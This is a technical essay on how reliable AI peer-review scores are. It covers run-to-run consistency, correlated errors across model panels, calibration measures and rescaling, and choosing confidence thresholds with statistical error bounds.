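*Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, an October 2026 study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, measured how consistently models score the same paper. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the researchers collected nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025 and 2026, with each model reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%.

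Voss treats these figures as a serious failure, but requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. A model that gave its usual score in 94% of runs, independently each time, would pass it on only about 54% of papers. The deviations were also small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Akella and colleagues' data showed that human reviewers usually differ by at least a point. A point can still decide the outcome of a borderline paper, so a single run is a poor basis for a verdict on such papers.

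GPT-6-Sol's steadiness is inconvenient for setting a threshold. If the operator derives accept-or-reject verdicts from its scores, the verdicts fully agree on at least 56.5% of the papers, and a threshold on agreement has to release all of those papers or none. An operator who wants to release only the safest fifth would need another score to choose among them.

Models also differ a lot in how consistently they repeat their own grades. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two models grade 52 pieces of research by AI agents, four times each. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the pieces, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Full agreement is less remarkable from GPT-6-Astra than from Claude Opus 5.5, so the same agreement threshold would mean different things for the two models.

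### Why a steady verdict can be wrong

Let $q$ be the chance that a single run gives the right verdict on a particular paper. If $q$ is .9, about nine of ten runs will be right. If $q$ is .1, about nine of ten will be wrong, and the confidence score will be just as high. Agreement shows how far $q$ is from one half but not whether it is above or below, and more runs only make the estimate of that distance more precise.

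Averaging ratings from several runs of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, removed noise, but the main problem was that the model rated nearly every paper above the cutoff for acceptance. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) averaged up to five of the model's ratings per paper and counted a rating of 6 or more as an acceptance. It compared these verdicts with the real decisions using kappa, which is 0 when they match no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. Kappa stayed between .046 and .052 however many runs were averaged. Moving the cutoff until the share of rejections matched the real one raised kappa to .288 with a single run.

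Newer models can be just as generous. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* includes Jev, a cheap scoring model that is not a conventional language model. Two of Jev's ratings of the same paper differed by only .14 points on average. When papers carried a statement that the authors had used no AI, Jev and one of the study's two Gemini models each rated 99% of them "weak accept" or higher. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. If the study's 150 papers were even roughly typical, most of those consistent ratings conflicted with the conference's decisions.

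A model can also be consistently harsh. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for all 200, and another did so for 17.5%. When Hamroun planted a methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, so the harshness did not indicate careful reading. If a model objects to every article, its repeated runs will agree, but that agreement doesn't show which articles are sound.

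### Asking several models

One remedy is to ask different models, since they may not share the same faults. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) invokes for screening papers. If each voter is right more than half of the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 90% with nine.

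The same paper expresses doubt that language models err independently, and the evidence supports this. Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. They carried out the whole reviewing process, from independent reviews through the authors' rebuttal and a discussion to the decision of an area chair (who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision). At each stage, the researchers compared the models' judgements with those recorded by the people who had handled the papers.

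Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors, so when one model rated a paper too high, the others tended to do the same.

The models also overlooked the same things. Together, the eight reviews omitted 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, so a weakness can be absent from all eight and still be one that a person would raise. This doesn't show that the models' reviews were worse overall, because the measure doesn't count problems that only the models noticed (Newsroom America, *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer*, 2026).

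After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. An operator who uses agreement as a confidence score should record the verdicts before the models see each other's reviews, because agreement afterwards is higher for reasons unrelated to the paper under review.

Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts that highlighted the missed weaknesses and instructions that discouraged conformity. No remedy both made the models' judgements independent again and improved the panel's scores.

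### The arithmetic of shared errors

A standard formula shows why correlated reviewers add so little. Suppose $n$ reviewers each score a paper with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have errors with correlation $r$. The error of their average score then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)$$

With independent errors, an average over $m$ reviewers would have the variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

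$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Eight reviewers with an error correlation of .3 count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6.

| Error correlation | 2 reviewers | 8 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 100 |
| .1 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| .3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| .5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most $1/r$ independent reviewers, where $r$ is the correlation between its models. When $r$ is .3, expanding the panel from eight models to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than one independent reviewer.

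This calculation is only an illustration. Mueller and colleagues arrived at 2.4 to 3.0 by comparing the panel with human reviewers, whose errors are also correlated and who may be individually better or worse than a model. The formula instead counts independent copies of the same reviewer. Both calculations give a number near 2.6 partly because .3 was chosen for the example.

Studies of other tasks found similar losses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with each question labeled by 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. The formula above gives that result when the error correlation is about .44.

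*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which Jev was confident and wrong about whether a text met a written criterion. Three language models judged the same cases, and each repeated 80 or 81 of the errors, but the reason is unclear. The models may all take the criterion literally and miss the same exceptions, or the cases may have no clear answer. The study had labels from several people for 72 of the 84 cases, and they were unanimous on only ten. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings that most of the human raters did not share.

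The models agreed with each other on many cases where people disagreed, so disagreement among models may not be a reliable way to identify borderline papers.

Similar verdicts can also come from superficial features. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and a few counts, such as the numbers of figures and tables. The classifier cannot follow an argument, yet it ranked papers much as one of PaperScorer's models did. Two PaperScorer models, built from the same base model but trained on different papers, also ranked whole papers fairly similarly (a correlation of .60), but their judgments of which small rewordings improve a paper had a correlation of only .05. The rewordings were meant to leave the science unchanged, so the low correlation doesn't show that the models ignore the science. Still, agreement between two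 models on a paper's rank is weak evidence that either has assessed the research.

### Unanimous verdicts

Mueller and colleagues also tested unanimity directly by having nine models act as area chair and decide on papers after reading the reviews. According to Newsroom America, all nine opposed the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when the reviews came from other models, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews.

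If nine models each independently disagreed with the conference on 30% of papers, all nine would disagree with it on about one paper in 50,000. The observed rate is thousands of times higher. That rate is a share of all submissions, including those on which the models split, so the error rate among unanimous verdicts must be at least as high. For example, if the nine were unanimous on 70% of submissions, 16% of their unanimous verdicts would have gone against the conference.

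Some of these verdicts may have been better than the conference's. Conference decisions are partly random, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, so even a panel of perfect judges would often disagree with them. The drop to 5.8% with human reviews is also partly because the conference based its decisions on those same reviews. Still, the comparison suggests that the source of the reviews matters more than the number of models that read them, since nine area chairs with the same incomplete reviews can all make the same mistake.

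If ten runs or nine models agree, the verdict probably isn't an accident of one run or a quirk of one model, but they may all have missed the same flaw or been too lenient. A split is stronger evidence of error, because one of two opposite verdicts on the same paper must be wrong. A split is therefore a good reason to abstain. A unanimous verdict is only as reliable as the same panel's unanimous verdicts have been on papers with known outcomes.

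## Turning scores into probabilities

A confidence score of .80 may be a token probability, a number the model wrote, or the share of ten runs that agreed. None of these necessarily means an 80% chance of being right. To estimate that chance, an operator has to compare the system's scores with the outcomes of papers it has already judged, and usually has to adjust the scores.

Calibration alone doesn't make a reviewer's scores useful for a threshold. Like the constant forecaster in the first section, a reviewer that gives every paper a 50% chance of acceptance is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the papers were accepted, but a threshold can't separate papers that all have the same score. Weather forecasters call a calibrated forecast "reliable", and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliable forecasts are easy to produce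 if they don't have to contain any information.

### Expected calibration error

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used these diagrams to show that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. To draw one, an operator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, such as .5 to .6 and .6 to .7, and plots the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many verdicts each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only three papers.

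Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin. For $n$ verdicts in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

The table applies this to the ten invented papers from the first section. A score on a boundary goes into the lower bin.

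| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 to .6 | 3 | .557 | .333 | .223 |
| .6 to .7 | 2 | .670 | .500 | .170 |
| .7 to .8 | 1 | .770 | 1.000 | .230 |
| .8 to .9 | 2 | .845 | .500 | .345 |
| .9 to 1 | 2 | .935 | 1.000 | .065 |

The weighted average of the gaps is .21. The same ten verdicts give an error of .13 if they all go into one bin and .37 if each has its own bin.

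Wide bins make the error look smaller because opposite mistakes cancel. For example, a bin might hold 50 verdicts at .71, of which 40 are right, and 50 at .79, of which 35 are right. The average confidence is .75 and 75% of the verdicts are right, so the gap is zero, even though the reviewer is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can only lower the measured error. It concludes that common methods of adjusting scores leave them less well calibrated than reported.

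Narrow bins, by contrast, spread the test cases too thinly, according to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026). Even a perfectly calibrated reviewer gets a calibration error above zero, because the share of right verdicts in a small bin varies by chance. PaperScorer's balanced ICLR test set has about 1,670 papers, or 167 per bin if they are spread evenly over ten bins. If about 70% of verdicts are right, chance alone produces an error of just under .03. Published differences of .01 between two systems on a test set of this size are therefore very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

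The choice of bins matters even more for stated confidence, because models repeat the same few numbers, and a small shift in a boundary can move every score of 95 into another bin. For GPT-5.2 on a test of general knowledge, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 bins changed the calibration error by up to about 13% of its value.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If $p_i$ is the acceptance probability of paper $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the conference accepted it and 0 if not,

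$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A reviewer that always gives a probability of 50% scores .25 regardless of the outcome, and the Center for Open Science used that value as the baseline for its replication contest.

The score combines calibration with the ability to tell papers apart, and a formula from weather forecasting separates the two. Put all papers with the same forecast $p_k$ into a group of size $n_k$, and let $a_k$ be the share of that group that the conference accepted. With $\bar a$ for the overall acceptance rate,

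$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration part is zero when every forecast matches the acceptance rate observed in its group. Resolution grows as the groups' acceptance rates move away from the overall rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the conference's overall acceptance rate.

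Suppose a conference accepts 50 of 100 papers. A reviewer gives 50 of the papers a .9 chance of acceptance, and the conference accepts 35 of them. It gives the other 50 a .1 chance, and the conference accepts 15. The uncertainty is .25, the resolution is $(.7-.5)^2 = .04$ and the calibration part is $(.9-.7)^2 = .04$. The total is $.25 - .04 + .04 = .25$, the same as for a reviewer that gives every paper a .5 chance, even though the first reviewer's probabilities are informative but too extreme and the  second's carry no information about which papers are accepted.

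If the first reviewer gave .7 and .3 instead, its Brier score would fall to .21. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses such comparisons to define the parts of the Brier score. The calibration part is how much correcting the probabilities would improve the score, here .25 − .21. The resolution part is how much the corrected forecast beats one that always gives the overall acceptance rate, which is also .25 − .21. In a guide to checking weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert conclude that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution.

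Resolution in this sense doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work. The reviewer in the example turns a forecast of .9 into an Accept verdict and a forecast of .1 into a Reject verdict, both with a confidence of .9, and 70% of each are right. Its forecasts separate accepted papers from rejected ones, but a threshold can't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones because they all have the same confidence. To assess a threshold, an operator should compute the same three parts with the confidence score as the forecast and "the verdict was right" as the outcome, which gives this reviewer a resolution of zero.

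The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if all papers in a group have the same forecast, so binning different forecasts together makes the sum approximate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version without bins, which forms the groups by fitting a rising step function to the outcomes. Brier scores from different conferences are also hard to compare. Always forecasting the overall acceptance rate scores .25 at a conference that accepts half of its papers but .214 at one that accepts 31%, with no more insight into any paper. Prati and Johari show that computing the average squared error separately for accepted and rejected papers avoids this problem.

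### Temperature scaling

The exaggerating reviewer is easy to correct, because all its probabilities are too extreme in the same way. Guo and colleagues' recommended method, temperature scaling, uses a single number to pull such probabilities towards the middle. It works on the log-odds of acceptance, which are zero at 50%, positive when acceptance is more likely and negative when rejection is:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{Accept}) - \log P(\text{Reject}), \qquad p = \sigma(\ell/\tau), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

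A temperature $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. A probability of .9 has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by 2.6 gives .85, and $\sigma(.85)$ is .70, so a temperature of 2.6 corrects both of the reviewer's forecasts at once. (The setting that makes repeated runs differ, also called temperature, divides the same kind of numbers, but it does so while the model is writing. Here the model has already answered.)

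The operator chooses $\tau$ on a calibration set, a collection of papers with known decisions that the model didn't train on. The usual choice is the value that gives the actual decisions the highest probability, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Konan and colleagues give several reasons not to minimise the calibration error directly. The error depends on the number of bins, it jumps when a paper moves from one bin to another, and a reviewer that can't rank papers at all can bring it to zero. The sum above is lowest only when the probabilities are the true ones.

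Some methods are more flexible than temperature scaling. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in $\sigma(a\ell + b)$, so it can also shift all the log-odds up or down. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the rate observed in that bin. Isotonic regression is similar, but the bin boundaries are fitted to the data, and a higher score never gets a lower probability. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling did surprisingly well on most of their datasets, even though it adjusts only one number.

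PaperScorer's scores needed little correction. The fitted temperature was 1.14 for its ICLR text model and 1.25 for the ICLR model that reads page images. On the balanced test set, calibration error fell from .027 to .023 for text and from .049 to .031 for images. Chance alone could produce an error of about .027 on 1,670 papers, so the text model may not have needed correcting.

### Adding the acceptance rate

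The balanced test set hides a much larger problem. PaperScorer was trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so its log-odds reflect a 50% acceptance rate, but real conferences reject most papers. Although the prompt for ICLR papers mentioned an acceptance rate of about 30%, the model's probabilities still followed the training data.

Konan and colleagues had a reason for the even split. When they trained on the natural mix, the text model recognised rejected ICLR papers far more often than accepted ones, with a gap of 34.5 percentage points. Balanced training cut the gap to 6.6 points. The real acceptance rate therefore has to come in afterwards, through Bayes' rule:

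$$\frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{paper})}{P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{paper})} = \frac{P(\text{paper} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{paper} \mid \text{rejected})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the acceptance rate. The first factor on the right is the evidence from the paper, meaning how much more typical it is of accepted papers than of rejected ones. The second is the odds before anyone has read it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. On balanced data the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the model's scaled log-odds are an estimate of the evidence alone. The corrected probability is

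$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\tau} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

At $\pi = .31$, the added term is −.80. A paper with no evidence either way gets a probability of .31 instead of .50.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on its original data, needs a correction when the classes become more or less common. The correction assumes label shift, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) illustrates with a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. For papers, this means the proportion accepted may change, but accepted papers must still look like the accepted papers in training, and rejected papers like the rejected ones.

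Konan and colleagues tested the correction on papers in their natural proportions. They used ICLR submissions and a second collection of papers from several machine-learning conferences, taken from the preprint site arXiv. The table shows the calibration error of the acceptance probability after temperature scaling (first two columns of numbers) and after Platt scaling (last column).

| Test papers and input | Without the rate | With the rate | Platt scaling |
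|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, page images | .127 | .023 | .022 |
| ICLR, text | .128 | .038 | .029 |
| Several conferences, page images | .132 | .033 | .017 |
| Several conferences, text | .148 | .042 | .031 |

Correcting for the acceptance rate reduced the error by about .10 in each row, while temperature scaling reduced it by less than .02 on the balanced ICLR set. The corrected probabilities were still slightly too low. For ICLR papers read as images, they averaged 29.3%, while the conference had accepted 31.3% of those papers.

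Platt scaling did slightly better everywhere because its intercept can correct for both the acceptance rate and any remaining bias. But the fitted intercept then depends on the calibration set's acceptance rate. With an explicit term for the acceptance rate, an operator can enter a new conference's rate without refitting.

While a conference is still under way, the operator has to estimate its acceptance rate from earlier years. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that this kind of adjustment leaves errors in the log-odds unchanged, although their effect on the probability varies. A wrong rate shifts every paper's log-odds by the same amount. If the operator enters 31% and the true rate is 27.4%, as at ICLR 2026, the log-odds are too high by .17. A paper shown at 50% should be at 46%, and one shown at 90% should be at 88%. These errors are small compared with those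 from leaving the rate out.

The correction can also do harm if the scores already reflect the acceptance rate. Jev, the scoring model from the previous section, gives probabilities close to the real rate, so adding the term would count the rate twice. Konan and colleagues instead subtracted the term for the balanced test sets. With Platt scaling, Jev's calibration error on ICLR papers in natural proportions was .021, slightly lower than PaperScorer's. But Jev's calibrated probabilities never exceed about 60%, so any threshold above that releases none of its Accept verdicts.

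### Why Accept verdicts are less reliable

The acceptance rate affects the two verdicts very differently. On the balanced test set, PaperScorer's image version correctly classified 69% of the accepted ICLR papers and 67% of the rejected ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 submissions, of which the conference accepts 310.

| | Conference accepts | Conference rejects | Share of verdicts right |
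|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict Accept | 214 | 228 | 48% |
| Verdict Reject | 96 | 462 | 83% |

The model recognises accepted and rejected papers about equally well, but more than twice as many papers are rejected, so more than half of its Accept verdicts are wrong. Konan and colleagues found that 47% of Accept verdicts and 82% of Reject verdicts were correct on papers in natural proportions, close to the results of the simple calculation.

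PaperScorer's verdict is Accept whenever the evidence favours acceptance at all, which after the correction means a probability of at least $\pi$, not .5. It can therefore be calibrated and still give the verdict Accept when rejection is more likely. For example, a paper with a probability of .40 gets the verdict Accept with a confidence of .40. The rule treats accepted and rejected papers evenly, but it doesn't maximise the number of correct verdicts. In the table, 68% of verdicts are correct, while rejecting every paper would give 69%.

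An operator who wants each verdict to be the more likely one can move the cutoff to .5. The paper at .40 then becomes a Reject with a confidence of .60. The papers that change verdict have probabilities between .31 and .5, so their confidence is below .5 under the old cutoff and at most .69 under the new one. If the confidence threshold is above .69, moving the cutoff makes no difference, because the verdicts on these papers are withheld either way.

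### The effect on a threshold

Suppose the evidence for two papers is equally strong in opposite directions, with log-odds of +1.5 and −1.5 after temperature scaling. On a balanced set, the first is an Accept and the second a Reject, both with 82% confidence, so a threshold of 80% releases both. At an acceptance rate of 31%, the log-odds become +0.7 and −2.3. The first paper now has a 67% chance of acceptance and the second a 91% chance of rejection, so the same threshold releases only the rejection.

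The next table shows how strong the scaled evidence must be for a verdict to reach 80% confidence.

| Acceptance rate | To release an Accept | To release a Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.39 or more | −1.39 or less |
| 31% | +2.19 or more | −.59 or less |
| 20% | +2.77 or more | 0 or less |

In the last row, a paper the model has no information about is already 80% likely to be rejected, so every Reject verdict passes the threshold. For PaperScorer's image version at 31%, the model's original acceptance probability in the middle row must be at least .94 for an Accept and at most .32 for a Reject.

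The example paper from the first section shows the same effect. Its acceptance probability was .25, so the verdict was Reject with a confidence of .75. A temperature of 1.25 lowers that confidence to .71, and then adjusting for the acceptance rate raises it to .84. With a threshold of .80, the system would now release the verdict instead of withholding it.

An operator who leaves out the acceptance rate may not notice the mistake, because the calibration error of the *confidence score* can still be very low. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and accepts 31% of them, and every paper has scaled evidence of +1.5 or −1.5. If the model is equally good at recognising both kinds of paper, it gives about 379 Accepts, of which 253 are right, and 621 Rejects, of which 564 are right. In total, 817 verdicts (82%) are right, which exactly matches the uncorrected confidence. The Accept verdicts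 are overconfident and the Reject verdicts underconfident, but the errors cancel because both kinds of verdict fall into the same bin. In their tests at natural acceptance rates, Konan and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the acceptance probability itself. Checking the two verdicts separately would also reveal the mistake.

### Which adjustments change the coverage–accuracy curve

An adjustment that keeps the order of the confidence scores leaves the coverage–accuracy curve unchanged (see the first section). Temperature scaling keeps the order when there are two possible verdicts and no acceptance-rate term.

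With more than two answers, as in a multiple-choice forecast of an experiment, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of questions ranked by confidence, as Rabanser and Papernot explain. Suppose the top answer to one question has a probability of .75 and three other answers have .083 each. On a second question, the top answer has .73 and the only other likely answer has .27. A temperature of 2 lowers the first top answer to .50 and the second to .62, so the second question now ranks higher.

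Histogram binning damages the curve in another way, by giving all verdicts in a bin the same score, so the operator can only choose among them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but its flat steps also create ties. An operator can keep the original scores to break them.

The acceptance-rate term adds the same amount to every paper's log-odds, so the ranking from most to least likely to be accepted stays the same. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* could therefore use PaperScorer's raw scores to rank rewrites of a paper. But a threshold applies to confidence in the verdict, and the term lowers confidence in Accept verdicts and raises it in Reject verdicts. The verdicts for the two papers at +1.5 and −1.5 had equal confidence before the correction, but afterwards the rejection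 has much higher confidence.

Once the acceptance-rate term is included, the temperature also affects how papers rank by confidence. Suppose two papers have unscaled log-odds of +3 and −1, and the acceptance rate is 31%. With a temperature of 1, the Accept has a confidence of 90% and the Reject 86%. With a temperature of 1.5, the Accept falls to 77% and the Reject to 81%, which reverses their order. A badly fitted temperature can therefore lead to the wrong papers being released, even at a fixed coverage.

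This reordering is an improvement if the acceptance rate is accurate, because it puts the verdicts more likely to be correct first. It also fills the released group with rejections. A curve drawn on a balanced test set shows neither effect, so an operator should redraw it with papers in their natural proportions before choosing a threshold.

The correction adds only one fact, which is the same for every paper at a conference, so it can't help the model tell two borderline papers apart without new information about each one. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on image classification, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the distance to the best possible curve almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because the average put the cases in a better order.

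## Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is compared with an abstention. An operator who can quantify both harms can calculate the threshold directly. Otherwise, the operator can choose a target accuracy and look for a threshold that meets it, but a threshold that meets the target on past papers often misses it on new ones.

### Chow's cost rule

Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$. If a verdict has probability $p$ of being right, releasing it costs $1-p$ on average and withholding it costs $d$. Releasing is the better choice when $1-p \le d$, which gives the rule Chow derived in 1970:

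$$\text{release the verdict if } p \ge 1-d$$

If a human review costs one unit and a wrong decision costs five, an abstention costs a fifth as much as an error, so $d$ is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. A verdict that is 80% likely to be right costs 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit on average, the same as a review.

The example assumes that human reviewers are always right. If they misjudge 10% of the papers the model abstains on, the expected loss from an abstention is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 units, and the threshold falls to 70%. Accept and Reject verdicts may also need different thresholds. Suppose human reviewers make no mistakes, and the loss is ten units for a wrong rejection and five for a wrong acceptance. The threshold is then 90% for Reject and 80% for Accept.

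*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule to score answers to factual questions. At a threshold $\tau$, a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and an abstention earns nothing. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-\tau$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above the threshold. At a threshold of .85, one mistake cancels out more than five right answers.

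The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions and used the model's token probability that its answer was true as the confidence score. With the raw score, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, 71.0% of the answers cleared the threshold and the model earned −.075 points per question, which is worse than never answering. Rescaling the score using 500 other questions cut the share of answers that cleared the threshold to 20.2% and raised the average to +.024 points per question. The rescaling didn't change the ranking of the answers, so the whole gain came from moving the cutoff.

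### Aiming for a target accuracy

Many operators can't quantify the harm an error does but can set a target for accuracy, such as 90% of released verdicts being right. They can then measure selective accuracy at every threshold on a calibration set and choose the lowest threshold that reaches the target. This keeps coverage as high as possible, and it works with any score that ranks verdicts well, calibrated or not.

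The accuracy on the calibration set is only an estimate. The rule picks a threshold where the estimate just reaches the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. Searching through many thresholds makes a shortfall more likely, because the chosen threshold may have done well by luck. With the ten invented papers from the first section and a target of 80%, the rule picks a threshold of .70, where five of six verdicts are right. A reviewer whose true accuracy at that threshold is 70% would get at least five of six right 42% of the time.

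For example, the calibration-trained model that missed its target in Luo and colleagues' medical test had reached 81.0% accuracy on the questions used to set the threshold, but that was only about 17 right answers out of 21.

Jung and colleagues measured how often the practical rule meets its target. They randomly split their data into a calibration set and a test set 1,000 times, and set a new threshold each time. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the rule met its target on the test set in 47.5%, 54.4% and 56.5% of runs on three collections of text pairs. When they skipped calibration and used the target itself as the threshold, they met the target in only 42.0% of runs on the first collection and less than 3% on the other two, because GPT-4-turbo was overconfident.

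An accuracy figure measured on the same cases used to set the threshold is likely to be too high. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which uses a model to predict the winners of A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a product), labels such figures "exploratory" for this reason.

### An upper bound on the error rate

Jung and colleagues replace the estimate with a deliberately pessimistic one. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, and a small probability $\delta$ that the procedure may fail. For each threshold, the operator counts the calibration cases it would release, $n$, and the wrong verdicts among them, $k$. The upper bound on the true error rate is then

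$$R^{+} = \max\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors among $n$ verdicts if each is wrong with probability $R$. The bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of $k$ or fewer errors is at least $\delta$. It is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

A reviewer with an error rate of 10% gets $n$ verdicts in a row right with probability $.9^n$, which first drops below .10 at $n = 22$. So if the reviewer makes no errors on 22 released cases, the operator can be 90% confident that its error rate is at most 10%. For an error rate of at most 5%, the operator needs 45 cases without an error. The table shows how many released cases the operator needs if some verdicts are wrong, again with 90% confidence.

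| Wrong verdicts | To certify 20% | To certify 10% | To certify 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 22 | 45 |
| 1 | 18 | 38 | 77 |
| 2 | 25 | 52 | 105 |

When the sample is small, the observed error rate must be far below the target to certify that target. Two errors in 52 cases is a rate of 3.8%, but this is only enough to certify an error rate of at most 10%. With 500 released cases, about 40 errors (8%) are still few enough to certify the same limit.

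The operator then tests the thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds $\alpha$, and uses the last one that passed. The next table shows this procedure on an invented calibration set of 400 papers, with a target error rate of 10% and $\delta = .10$.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% |
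| .90 | 70 | 2 | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| .85 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| .80 | 130 | 10 | 7.7% | 11.6% |
| .75 | 160 | 16 | 10.0% | not tested |

The test fails at a threshold of .80, so the operator uses .85, which gives 25% coverage. Under the practical rule, if error rates keep rising below .75, the operator would choose .75, which would give 40% coverage but no assurance about new papers.

Stopping at the first failure makes it safe to test many thresholds. Each bound can be too low with a probability of up to $\delta$, so an operator who tried a hundred thresholds and kept any that passed would have many chances to be misled. With a fixed order, the procedure can end at a threshold that is too lenient only if it first passes the strictest such threshold, and the probability of passing that test by luck is at most $\delta$. Kotte (2026) points out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM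 Outputs?* that the argument works even if the error rate goes up and down from one threshold to the next.

The operator has to fix the confidence score and the list of thresholds before looking at the outcomes. Trying a second score because the first one failed gives the operator another chance to find a passing threshold by luck, so the analysis has to correct for it. For the same reason, an operator who combines several scores or fits a temperature should do so on papers that aren't used to set the threshold.

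Starting at the strictest threshold can end the procedure immediately. That threshold might release only three papers, and even if all three verdicts are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 54%. Kotte skips thresholds that release fewer than 20 cases, which is legitimate because the rule depends only on the scores and not on which verdicts were right. One early error can still end the procedure too soon, so *I-CALM* (2026) starts from several preset thresholds and divides $\delta$ among them. With five starting points, each test has to hold with 98% confidence, which takes 38 cases without an error instead of 22.

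### Cascades of cheap and strong models

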